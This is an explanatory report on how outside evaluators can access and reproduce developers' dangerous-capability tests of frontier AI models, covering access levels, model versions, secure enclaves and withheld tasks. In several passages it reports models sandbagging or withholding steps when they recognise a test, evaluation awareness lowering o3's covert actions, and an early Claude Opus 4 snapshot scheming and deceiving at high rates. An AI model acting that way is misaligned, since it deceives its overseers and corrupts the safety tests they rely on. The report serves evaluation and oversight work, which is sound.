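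Some refusals are also hard to detect, because a model may answer politely but leave out the decisive step, and the grader will mark the answer wrong. Access to the model's raw reasoning helps testers identify these cases. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but public products often show only a summary of it. The full text may include the step that the model withheld from its answer, or show that the model identified a possible test and deliberately did badly. OpenAI gave several organisations this access for GPT-5 and says it allowed them to identify such cases. Outsiders also need the raw reasoning to reproduce any result about the reasoning itself, such as how often a model mentions that it might be in a test.

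### Probabilities, fine-tuning and weights

All of this is black-box access, in which the outsider sees only the text the model produces. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. With these probabilities, an outsider can reproduce benchmark scores that depend on comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, and can also measure scores more precisely. If a model picks the right option 55% of the time, five attempts at the question give an estimate with a typical error of 22 percentage points, while the probabilities can give the 55% directly. This works for short, fixed answers, but not for an essay or for an agent's attempt to break into a server, which can succeed in countless ways.

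Charnock and colleagues also count control over how the model picks its words as grey-box access. Without it, outsiders can't match settings such as top-p and top-k, which are the likely reason one model in the institutes' joint exercise was sensitive to temperature and the other was not.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples. An outsider can do this through an interface that trains a private copy on the developer's servers, so the developer doesn't have to release the weights. Outsiders need this access to reproduce any score that the developer obtained by fine-tuning. Without it, they may underestimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do, especially if customers can fine-tune it themselves. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, so outsiders who aren't given a helpful-only model can try to make their own, although it may be more or less capable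 than the developer's.

White-box access lets the outsider see and change the model's internals, including its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients (which show how the output would change if the inputs or weights did). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes full access from "de facto white-box" access, in which the outsider can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. Either would let an outsider reproduce results that a developer got by reading or altering activations. Without such access, the outsider has to take those results on trust and may miss abilities that the model has learned not to show. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

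Most dangerous capability scores come from question sets and agent tasks, which can be run without access to the model's internals. Evaluators trying to reproduce a score therefore usually benefit much more from replacing a model that refuses with a helpful-only version than from then getting the weights as well.

### Access, information and time

According to Charnock and colleagues, an outsider needs access to the model, information about it, and enough time. They combine these into Access Levels (ALs), each of which includes everything in the level below.

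| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and a helpful-only model, with filters on or off; raw reasoning | Short statements, for example on whether internal results conflict | Standing instructions; topics in the training data; safeguards and how well they perform |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning; sampling settings; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Detailed description of methods | Set-up of tools; settings used when the model runs |
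| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the outsider defines; the filters themselves | Full reports and transcripts | Design of the scaffold; detailed breakdown of the training data |

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. These levels are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade a whole audit rather than the access behind it. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because ordinary interfaces and legal agreements can handle most of the risk.

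The levels bundle kinds of access in a way that suits independent tests better than reruns. To rerun an agent test, an outsider might need only AL1 access to the model but would also need the scaffold's design, which comes with AL3. The transcripts needed for a re-analysis also come only with AL3, bundled with gradients, although a developer can hand over transcripts without exposing any weights. None of the lists includes the developer's test questions or graders, so an outsider could in principle have the highest level of access and still be unable to start a rerun.

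Charnock and colleagues allow for a company giving an outside tester different levels of access, information and time. More of one can partly make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities let a tester with little time get more precise results from fewer answers. But even a full description of the training data may not reveal a hidden trigger that a tester could find in the activations. A model report should therefore state separately how much access, information and time the tester received, instead of giving a single level.

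The weakest form of information in the scheme is a bare assurance. OpenAI gave METR one, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An outsider can learn of a conflict from such a statement but can't check whether the statement is true.

### What developers have given outsiders

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' outside testing. Much of its information came from the companies' answers to a survey.

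| Developer and model | Highest access reported | Outside testers | Limits on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Nine named organisations, including UK AISI, CAISI, METR and SecureBio | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Unnamed | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | A Chinese state research academy | None |
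| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with filters off | Unnamed | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version of the model; depth not stated | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Not stated |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Nothing reported | None reported | Not stated |

A "base model" has had no training to refuse requests. The second column gives the most access that any tester received, so a typical tester may have had less. Cybersecurity and biology testers used versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards, which would have let them measure how much refusals lowered the scores.

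None of the five companies that described outside testing reported giving testers more than black-box access. Based on these answers, an outside tester could have reproduced a score from GPT-5's helpful-only version, but not one that depended on token probabilities, fine-tuning or activations. A tester with the Gemini access shown in the table would still have encountered the refusals that lower a score from 60% to 40%.

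Companies have sometimes given more access. Charnock and colleagues cite cases in which companies let outsiders fine-tune a model, change its sampling settings or see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, with scores, design details and known weaknesses. These cases are the basis for calling AL2 the current state of the art, but they involve different models and different years, including 2022 and 2023. They show that each kind of access is possible, not that any one tester has had all of them.

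Evidence from 2026 suggests that outside testing has increased, but does not clearly show that testers have deeper access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", which describes the range of testers more than what they could see. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements that provide for testing before release. A tester's access can also change from one model to the next, as UK AISI's did between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1.

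### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

Apollo Research says it works with all the leading developers on tests before release, but it still considers black-box access inadequate. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, bases its argument on evaluation awareness, which means that some models can tell they are being tested and behave differently because of it.

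In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider with ordinary access could not have run these experiments, because they require changing the model's reasoning while it is working.

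Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. When Anthropic suppressed these internal signals in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to at least raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can make its model less aware of being tested, as Anthropic can, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. As a general rule, Apollo proposes that they get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that something else works equally well.

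The figures support the case for tests of deception better than for tests of capability. They concern what models choose to do, while a virology score measures what a model can do. Sandbagging links the two, because a model that recognises a virology test and does badly on purpose would get a misleadingly low score. Its activations might reveal this, but a rerun would not, since the model would probably recognise the test again and do just as badly. Apollo Research also has an interest in the outcome, because it specialises in detecting deception and deeper access would let it do more of that work. That interest doesn't affect the numbers from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic produced itself.

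Parity is the part of the proposal that matters most for reruns. If a developer suppresses the model's evaluation awareness during a test and publishes the score, an outsider without the same control cannot repeat the test. But a company that tested its model only through ordinary queries could comply fully by offering outsiders the same access, however weak its own elicitation had been.

### Models that anyone can download

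When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can try to rerun its dangerous capability evaluations. Testers don't need approval, and nobody can withdraw the model later. They can also read token probabilities, train away refusals and inspect activations. Charnock and colleagues note that white-box methods have proved most useful on these models, where researchers have used them to find harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging.

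Downloadable weights may not include the version of the model that produced the published result. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for biology and cybersecurity to test whether an attacker could bring it to the company's "High" risk level in either area. OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned versions, which would have been the most dangerous. An outsider who wants to repeat the test has to repeat the fine-tuning first, starting from the released weights.

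When an outsider fine-tunes a model's public weights to check a developer's result, a lower score is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer reports 55% for its fine-tuned version, below a threshold of 60%, and the outsider gets 48%. The outsider may have had worse training data or less computing power, so the 48% neither confirms nor undermines the 55%. A score of 65%, however, would show that the developer had underestimated what an attacker could achieve, even if its 55% was accurate for its own version. Open weights therefore let outsiders prove that a reassuring result was too low, but don't guarantee that they can reproduce it.

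OpenAI invited outside assessors to review the fine-tuning rather than repeat it. Over several weeks, it shared evaluation outputs and details of its method with them. It changed the process in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. That is a good reason not to expect outsiders to repeat the training, but a weaker reason to prevent them from testing the fine-tuned version, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A developer that has published the original model could still give outsiders access to the fine-tuned version through a protected interface.

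As with closed models, evaluators who download the weights don't get the developer's private test questions, its graders or, often, its scaffold. The downloaded model may also differ from the product most people use, because a company that hosts the model can add its own filters and instructions.

### What could go wrong

Developers have four main reasons to limit access: somebody could steal the model, learn trade secrets or misuse the model's abilities, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out the security risks. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from the leading AI companies. Google supported the work. The report's matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight risks, and the table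 shows the parts most relevant to checking a developer's results.

| Access | Theft of the model | Copying the developer's methods | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
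| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without this access, "medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The full matrix also covers stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test ends, both of which make every other risk worse. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative.

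They conclude that changing a model's internals carries the highest risk, and that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall. This is encouraging for reruns, which mostly need queries and the developer's test materials. But an accidental leak of evaluation data would be serious, because questions and transcripts about weapons could help an attacker or spoil the test.

The matrix is too coarse in two places that matter here. It has a single row for queries, so a public chatbot and a helpful-only model get the same rating for harmful use, although only the second will readily help with an attack. It also groups fine-tuning through an interface with direct changes to the weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes a private copy on the developer's servers can't alter the model that customers use, so the "high" rating for tampering probably overstates the danger there.

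The risk of theft depends mainly on whether the weights leave the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta sent its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against sending out copies of a secret model, but it is little evidence that letting evaluators query one is dangerous. Queries carry a smaller risk, distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on a large number of the original model's answers. A test of a few thousand questions would provide much less training data than a long campaign of automated queries.

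Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, so sharing them can leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They also consider a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack. To reduce these risks, they propose safeguards familiar from other industries, namely non-disclosure agreements, screening, accounts that expire automatically, and access only to what the task requires. To save staff time, they suggest standard procedures and a single contact at the company for evaluators.

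Logging, one of the usual safeguards, conflicts with evaluators' wish to keep their questions private. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review sessions, which could expose an evaluator who was misusing the model or trying to copy it. But an evaluator's questions lose their value if the developer can train on them, so all five companies that described their outside testing in 2025 offered some arrangement under which they did not keep evaluators' inputs and outputs. A developer that can't see the questions will find it harder to notice misuse. The conflict is milder in a rerun, because the developer already knows the questions and learns nothing new by logging the sessions.

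### Access without handing over the weights

A developer can give evaluators deep access at its offices without sending out the weights. Charnock and colleagues say that secure reading rooms, escorts and visitor screening are routine in other industries. Tlaie and Farrell's 2025 paper treats on-site evaluation as "preferred but currently unfeasible". On-site work could allow white-box tests, but evaluators would have to trust the developer's machines, as they would in a witnessed run.

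A secure enclave requires less trust. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The developer puts in the model and the evaluator puts in the questions, without either seeing what the other put in. Both approve the program that runs the model on the questions.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early trial by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for such evaluations. The 2024 trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial gave useful feedback but did not protect any real secrets.

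The first trial with real secrets took place in 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outsiders had tested a Gemini model in an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report from the participants, describes the method. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's institute then tested the model on prompts of its own. According to OpenMined, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

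This shows that enclaves work with a commercial developer's secret model, but "frontier-class" overstates what that model was. Flash-Lite was the small, cheap version of its generation, and Google had released newer models by August 2026. A much larger model would have to run across many chips at once. AILuminate tests how a model responds to harmful requests, not whether it could carry out an attack. Both testers used questions that Google had not seen, so they ran independent tests rather than repeating any result Google had published.

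An enclave's hardware can sign a record of which program and model file it ran, which would strengthen a witnessed run. For a rerun, this is more useful than secrecy, because the developer already knows its own questions. If both sides agreed, the program could also read the model's activations and release only a summary, giving the outsider a form of de facto white-box access. The Gemini trial did not attempt this.

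CAISI is working on the same problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March. The two organisations will study ways to evaluate models while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential, and the results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement reports no test of a frontier model.

Cryptographic proofs are further from use. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its model, run the test itself and then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the fingerprinted model produced the answers, without revealing the weights. An outsider would check the proof instead of running the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on such proofs but think these tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. Even a perfect proof of the computation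 would not show that the testers had elicited the model's full ability, or that the fingerprinted file was the version the public received.

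## Testing the same version of the model

The same model name can refer to several versions. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. A score for "Claude Opus 4.6" could come from either checkpoint, the released version, or a helpful-only version like the one Anthropic used in some of its tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.

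### What identifies a version

The same checkpoint can give different scores depending on how it is set up and run. The developer can change the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the filters, or how long the model reasons before it answers. The software that runs the model can also affect scores, for instance if it rounds the weights to save memory. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) warns that the public product may score slightly differently from the published figures because of system updates, final parameters and the system prompt.

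The interface can also affect a test. METR reported that the interface it used to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no setting for requesting several answers at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. To compensate, METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, although tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly.

Sometimes the published name is incomplete. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, answering readers' questions on the forum LessWrong, confirmed that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this.

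To repeat a score exactly, an outsider would need to match everything in this table.

| Identifier | What it pins down | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-0806 | The version the developer says it is serving | Anyone can read the name; only the developer can see which file is behind it |
| Hash of the weights | The exact file | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise the developer, or an outsider using a secure enclave |
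| Date and time of each request | Which updates could have affected the answers | The outsider, from its own logs |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions | The developer |
| Filters | What gets blocked | The developer; outsiders can send requests that a filter should block |
| Reasoning and sampling settings | How the model produces its answers | The outsider can record what it requested; the developer can confirm what the system applied |
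| Serving software | Rounding, length limits, handling of errors | The developer |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a different hash, so two matching hashes mean, for practical purposes, that the files are identical. With a closed model, an outsider usually has to trust the developer to report the hash correctly, but it would still be worth printing in a model report. If a developer gave a tester one hash in April and published another for the model it released in May, readers would know that the tester had worked on a different version. They could not tell from the hashes how different the two versions were, because a tiny correction and a month of extra training both produce an unrelated code.

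Outsiders can also do a rough check by asking the model the same few hundred harmless questions at the start and end of their access, and again after release. A change in the score that is too large to be chance means that something is different. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the model is the same, because extra safety training could alter its answers about viruses without affecting its answers about geography.

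### When outsiders tested a different version

OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, along with some of its own results. METR ran quick experiments and found that the model's abilities seemed to lie between those of GPT-4o and o1, in line with OpenAI's figures. OpenAI also ran a final round of automated tests on the model it launched. In its account of METR's work, OpenAI doesn't explain how the earlier checkpoint differed from that model. A conclusion as broad as "between GPT-4o and o1" would probably still hold after a small change in the model, but an exact score might not.

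Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for scheming before the model's release in May 2025. It advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally, because the snapshot deceived people at such high rates. Anthropic had observed similar behavior itself and attributed it largely to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful system prompts, which Anthropic had not yet mitigated when Apollo Research ran its tests.

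Anthropic then released a later version. It wrote in its model report that it had no results from the same tests on the final model. Anthropic believed that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models, because it had tried similar scenarios with its own tools. It may not have been able to run the same tests. Anthropic (2025) later wrote that Apollo Research had not shared the full details of its evaluations.

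In June, four weeks after the release, Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compared the two versions on the same seven tasks. When the instructions gave the model only a goal, or in one task no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the snapshot, but still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the instructions told the model that only its goal mattered, the overall rate did not differ significantly between the versions, and the released version did better on four tasks and worse on three.

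These results only partly support Anthropic's belief. If the fault was excessive obedience to system prompts and Anthropic had fixed it, the model should have improved most where the prompts were most forceful, but Apollo Research found no significant improvement there. The goals in those prompts, such as promoting renewable energy, were not harmful, so a fix aimed at harmful prompts may have missed them. When it advised Anthropic, Apollo Research did not know which safeguards Anthropic planned to add, and it later said that it should have recommended investigating the cause and doing more safety training before deployment.

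Testers have since become more precise about versions. Apollo Research's list of its assessments, *Scheming research*, describes the GPT-5.4 that Apollo tested as "near-final" and the GPT-5.5 as a "representative final checkpoint". METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had given it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 early checkpoints and final launch candidates, while xAI said it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through its last round of safety tests.

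Anthropic tried another solution for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers sent the company summaries of their first findings, and it tried to reproduce them on both the snapshots and the final version. This takes little work and can show whether a problem has survived further training. But the developer is checking its own final model, and a summary may lack the detail needed to repeat a test properly.

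### Meta's Llama 4 in a public ranking

In April 2025 Meta entered an unreleased version of Llama 4 in LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Meta released the official Llama 4, users noticed that it lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

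Meta's entry on LMArena was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models.

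The ranking measured popularity rather than dangerous capability, but a developer could mislead readers of a model report in the same way, by publishing a score for one version and releasing another. Users noticed the mismatch because they could compare the released model's answers with those they had seen on the site. Nobody outside the company could make that comparison for a private test of an unreleased model.

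*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena in one month before the Llama 4 release. Developers could withdraw variants that did badly. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. If each rating had a typical chance error of 10 points, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has an interest in the rules because its own models are in the ranking. LMArena still allows private testing of several variants.

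LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, last updated in September 2025, limits the leaderboard to publicly available models. If people voted on a model before its release, its score counts as preliminary until the public version has received enough votes. Developers could likewise mark outside results from an early checkpoint as preliminary in their model reports until someone has repeated a sample of the test on the released version.

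### How many days outsiders get

The next table shows how long outsiders had access to particular models before release. Most of the figures come from miclchen, who used an AI model to collect passages from model reports and evaluators' pages, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The table covers only models whose developers or testers published how long access lasted, so it may not be typical.

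| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
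| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

The first figure for o3 comes from OpenAI and the second from METR. They agree if OpenAI was counting working days. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided but not how long METR had access to it.

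None of these periods clearly reaches the European Commission's standard of 20 business days. The closest is for GPT-5, where METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release. However, METR's evaluation lasted three weeks, and according to the Future of Life Institute, no outsider had continuous access to the model for more than three weeks. Two other companies reported longer periods for unnamed testers: three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for Grok 4.

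Calendar days overstate the time available. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included only six weekdays, in which it assessed two checkpoints.

An outside team could rerun the hypothetical virology test in three working days if it had already installed the developer's software and practised on an older model. The 1,000 answers might take a day, and the team could spend the other two confirming the settings and regrading a sample by hand. It could not do much about a surprising result in that time.

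**One or two weeks** would also allow time to rerun some agent tasks, read the failed attempts and write a report. That matches UK AISI's estimate for a light round of automated tests with quality control. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new scaffolds or rerun failed tests. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and could not finish a like-for-like comparison of scaffolds. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

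Twenty business days would probably be enough to investigate a gap between the two scores by changing one part of the set-up at a time. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may keep training the model during this longer period, so the version that outsiders study can end up too different from the one it releases.

Outsiders can reduce this problem by doing the slow work on an early checkpoint and saving the final one for the measurement. METR did something similar with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It read many failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and identified seven faulty tasks. Leaving those tasks out of the later model's result raised METR's estimate of its time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Because the faults were in the tasks, METR didn't have to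 find them again for the later model. A developer could therefore give outsiders an early checkpoint for several weeks and the final version for the last three to five working days, without delaying the release by a month.

### After an update or retirement

A result can also become impossible to repeat if the developer updates the model without changing its name or stops offering it. When Apollo Research reran its tests on OpenAI's o1 for the June 2025 comparison, the results did not exactly match those it had published six months earlier. The cause may have been chance, a change to the tests or a change in the service, and the new scores alone are not enough to determine which.

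Old versions of a model are also useful when tests improve. Apollo Research wrote that it was preparing better scheming tests, but they were not ready in time for the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot. If Anthropic kept that snapshot and let Apollo Research retest it, the new tests could help settle whether the advice against deployment was too cautious.

Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication needs "stable" access, meaning that outsiders can keep using the same model after newer ones replace it. They add that this would make it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. To make a rerun possible, the developer would have to preserve every model version behind a published score, including any helpful-only version, along with the system prompt, filters and serving software. It would also have to keep any language model that graded the answers.

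Storing a model costs much less than running it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. The file takes up two terabytes, and storing it at $25 per terabyte a month costs $600 a year. If the model needs 16 processors at $3 an hour each, running it all year costs about $420,000, while running it for a one-week retest costs about $8,000. A developer that stored five versions and loaded one only when an outsider had a good reason to test it would therefore pay very little for hardware.

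The other costs are harder to estimate. Engineers would have to keep old software working on newer machines, and security staff would have to protect every stored copy. A helpful-only version would be especially attractive to a thief, even after newer models had surpassed its abilities. Both costs are reasons to preserve only the versions used to produce published results, rather than every checkpoint.

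Developers should at least announce when they withdraw a version. Such records can easily be wrong, even when they are public. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had silently disappeared from LMArena's comparisons, while its official list of retired models contained only 47. In a later policy, LMArena promises to publicly list every model it retires from the comparisons.

How long a developer should keep a version of a model depends on how it uses that version's score. A developer may argue that a new model is safe because it scores no higher than an older one, perhaps years after withdrawing the older model from sale. That argument relies on the older result, so the developer should keep the older version available for reruns for as long as it makes the argument.

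## Tasks, graders and agent software

An outsider with the right checkpoint still needs everything else used in the test. The table lists the main items and what happens when the outsider lacks the original.

| Item | Without the original |
|---|---|
| Questions or tasks | The outsider is running an independent test |
| Answer key | A right answer may count as wrong, or the reverse |
| Grading rules | Teams treat refusals, partial answers and cheating differently |
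| Grader model and its prompt | The same answer can get a different grade |
| Scaffold | The agent may lose track of its earlier work |
| Tools | The agent has to find slower ways to do the same job |
| Test environment | A missing file or blocked connection can stop a capable agent |
| Human baseline data | The score may reproduce, but nobody can check the comparison with experts |

A developer can usually share its scoring program and tool settings at little risk. Tasks and answer keys are harder to share, and many developers keep them private.

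### When a public test changes

A public benchmark should avoid most of these problems if the developer ran it unchanged, because anyone can download the questions and answers. ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. But as McCaslin and colleagues point out, the version in OpenAI's report on o3 has open-ended questions, which OpenAI used to make the test "harder and more realistic".

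Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions on a test and guesses the rest. If the test is multiple choice with four options per question, the model will guess about a quarter of the remaining 60% correctly and score about 55%. On an open-ended version it will score 40%. If the developer used the open-ended version, an outsider who ran the public multiple-choice version would get a score about 15 points higher and might wrongly conclude that the developer had under-elicited the model.

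The outsider could not easily recreate the open-ended version either. Questions that ask "which of the following" would need rewording. Grading would require a rubric and a grader instead of a list of correct letters, and someone would have to decide how to score an answer that fixes the protocol in a way the question's writer did not foresee. Human scores on the multiple-choice version would no longer be a fair comparison.

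Replacing the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones probably improved the test. Scientists in a laboratory don't have four answers to choose from, and having memorised the correct letters during training would help a model little. But the result is a different test, even though it kept the original name. Since the original questions are already public, a developer in this position would usually lose little by also publishing the reworded questions and the rubric.

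### Why developers keep tasks private

Some tasks are dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biology evaluations describes information hazards, where details could help somebody cause harm, and attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a kind of misuse they had not considered. The answer key is often more hazardous than the questions. For example, a question asking why a virus culture failed reveals very little, but a rubric listing the likely causes and their remedies would help someone fix the culture.

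A developer could give an outsider the questions, keep the rubric and grade the new answers itself. This would protect the rubric but leave the developer in control of grading, where many errors occur. Letting the outsider grade at least a sample of the answers on the developer's premises would be better.

DualChem withheld its questions to keep them from leaking into training data, which is a concern even when questions are harmless. The Canadian guidance for evaluators argues for maximum transparency but, according to UK AISI, accepts leakage as a reason to withhold some datasets.

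Developers may also lack the right to share a test. If a contractor wrote the questions or built the test network, the contract may forbid the developer to share them. A contractor that sells the same test to several companies has a commercial reason to insist on this. The outsider may then have to get the test from the contractor, which could be an advantage because the developer could not influence which tasks the outsider received.

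### Tiers, attestations and held-back samples

The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of disclosure for biology evaluations, based on discussions among its member companies and other experts. The last column of the table shows how each level affects an outsider who wants to rerun a test.

| Tier | Who gets the information | Examples | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Type of test; models tested; one example question per benchmark, with hazardous details removed; overall scores; full methods for public benchmarks | Rerun an unaltered public benchmark |
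| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Full threat models; detailed methods; outline of scaffolds and fine-tuning | Imitate a private test with new questions |
| 3 | Those who need it for a decision, such as the developer, an evaluator or a security agency | Private questions; training data; specific weaknesses of a model | Rerun a private test, if the rest is available |

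Evaluators and government bodies can receive tier 3 material, so the scheme still lets them rerun private tests. But they qualify only if the material is "decision relevant" for them, and the Forum doesn't explain who judges that. The developer probably will, since it holds the questions.

The Forum reports that many experts wanted details of elicitation to be public, but there was not enough agreement to move them from tier 2 to tier 1. It suggests that developers could still publish general facts, such as how many hours testers spent improving the model's performance.

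Some experts also argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. They reason that such a claim needs outside review, and that publishing the details seems less hazardous if the model can't help with an attack. The second reason is partly circular, since the details are less hazardous only if the claim is true, which is what the reviewers would be checking. It would be safer to show the details to an institute first and publish them after it agrees.

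STREAM accepts an outside statement, which McCaslin and colleagues call an "attestation", in place of a secret detail. They flag some items as especially likely to need one, but developers may use attestations for anything they reasonably believe should not be public. An attestation could therefore cover one redacted question or almost the whole method.

The value of an outside review of withheld test material depends on what the reviewer did. Suppose a developer withholds its 200 virology questions and UK AISI reviews them. If UK AISI states only that it reviewed them, a reader learns little. If it states that it received all 200, chose 40 at random, compared those 40 with the published description and regraded the model's answers to them, a reader knows which faults it could have found. A random sample of 40 would almost certainly include at least one wrong answer key if 20 of the 200 were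 wrong, but it would miss every wrong key about 40% of the time if only four were.

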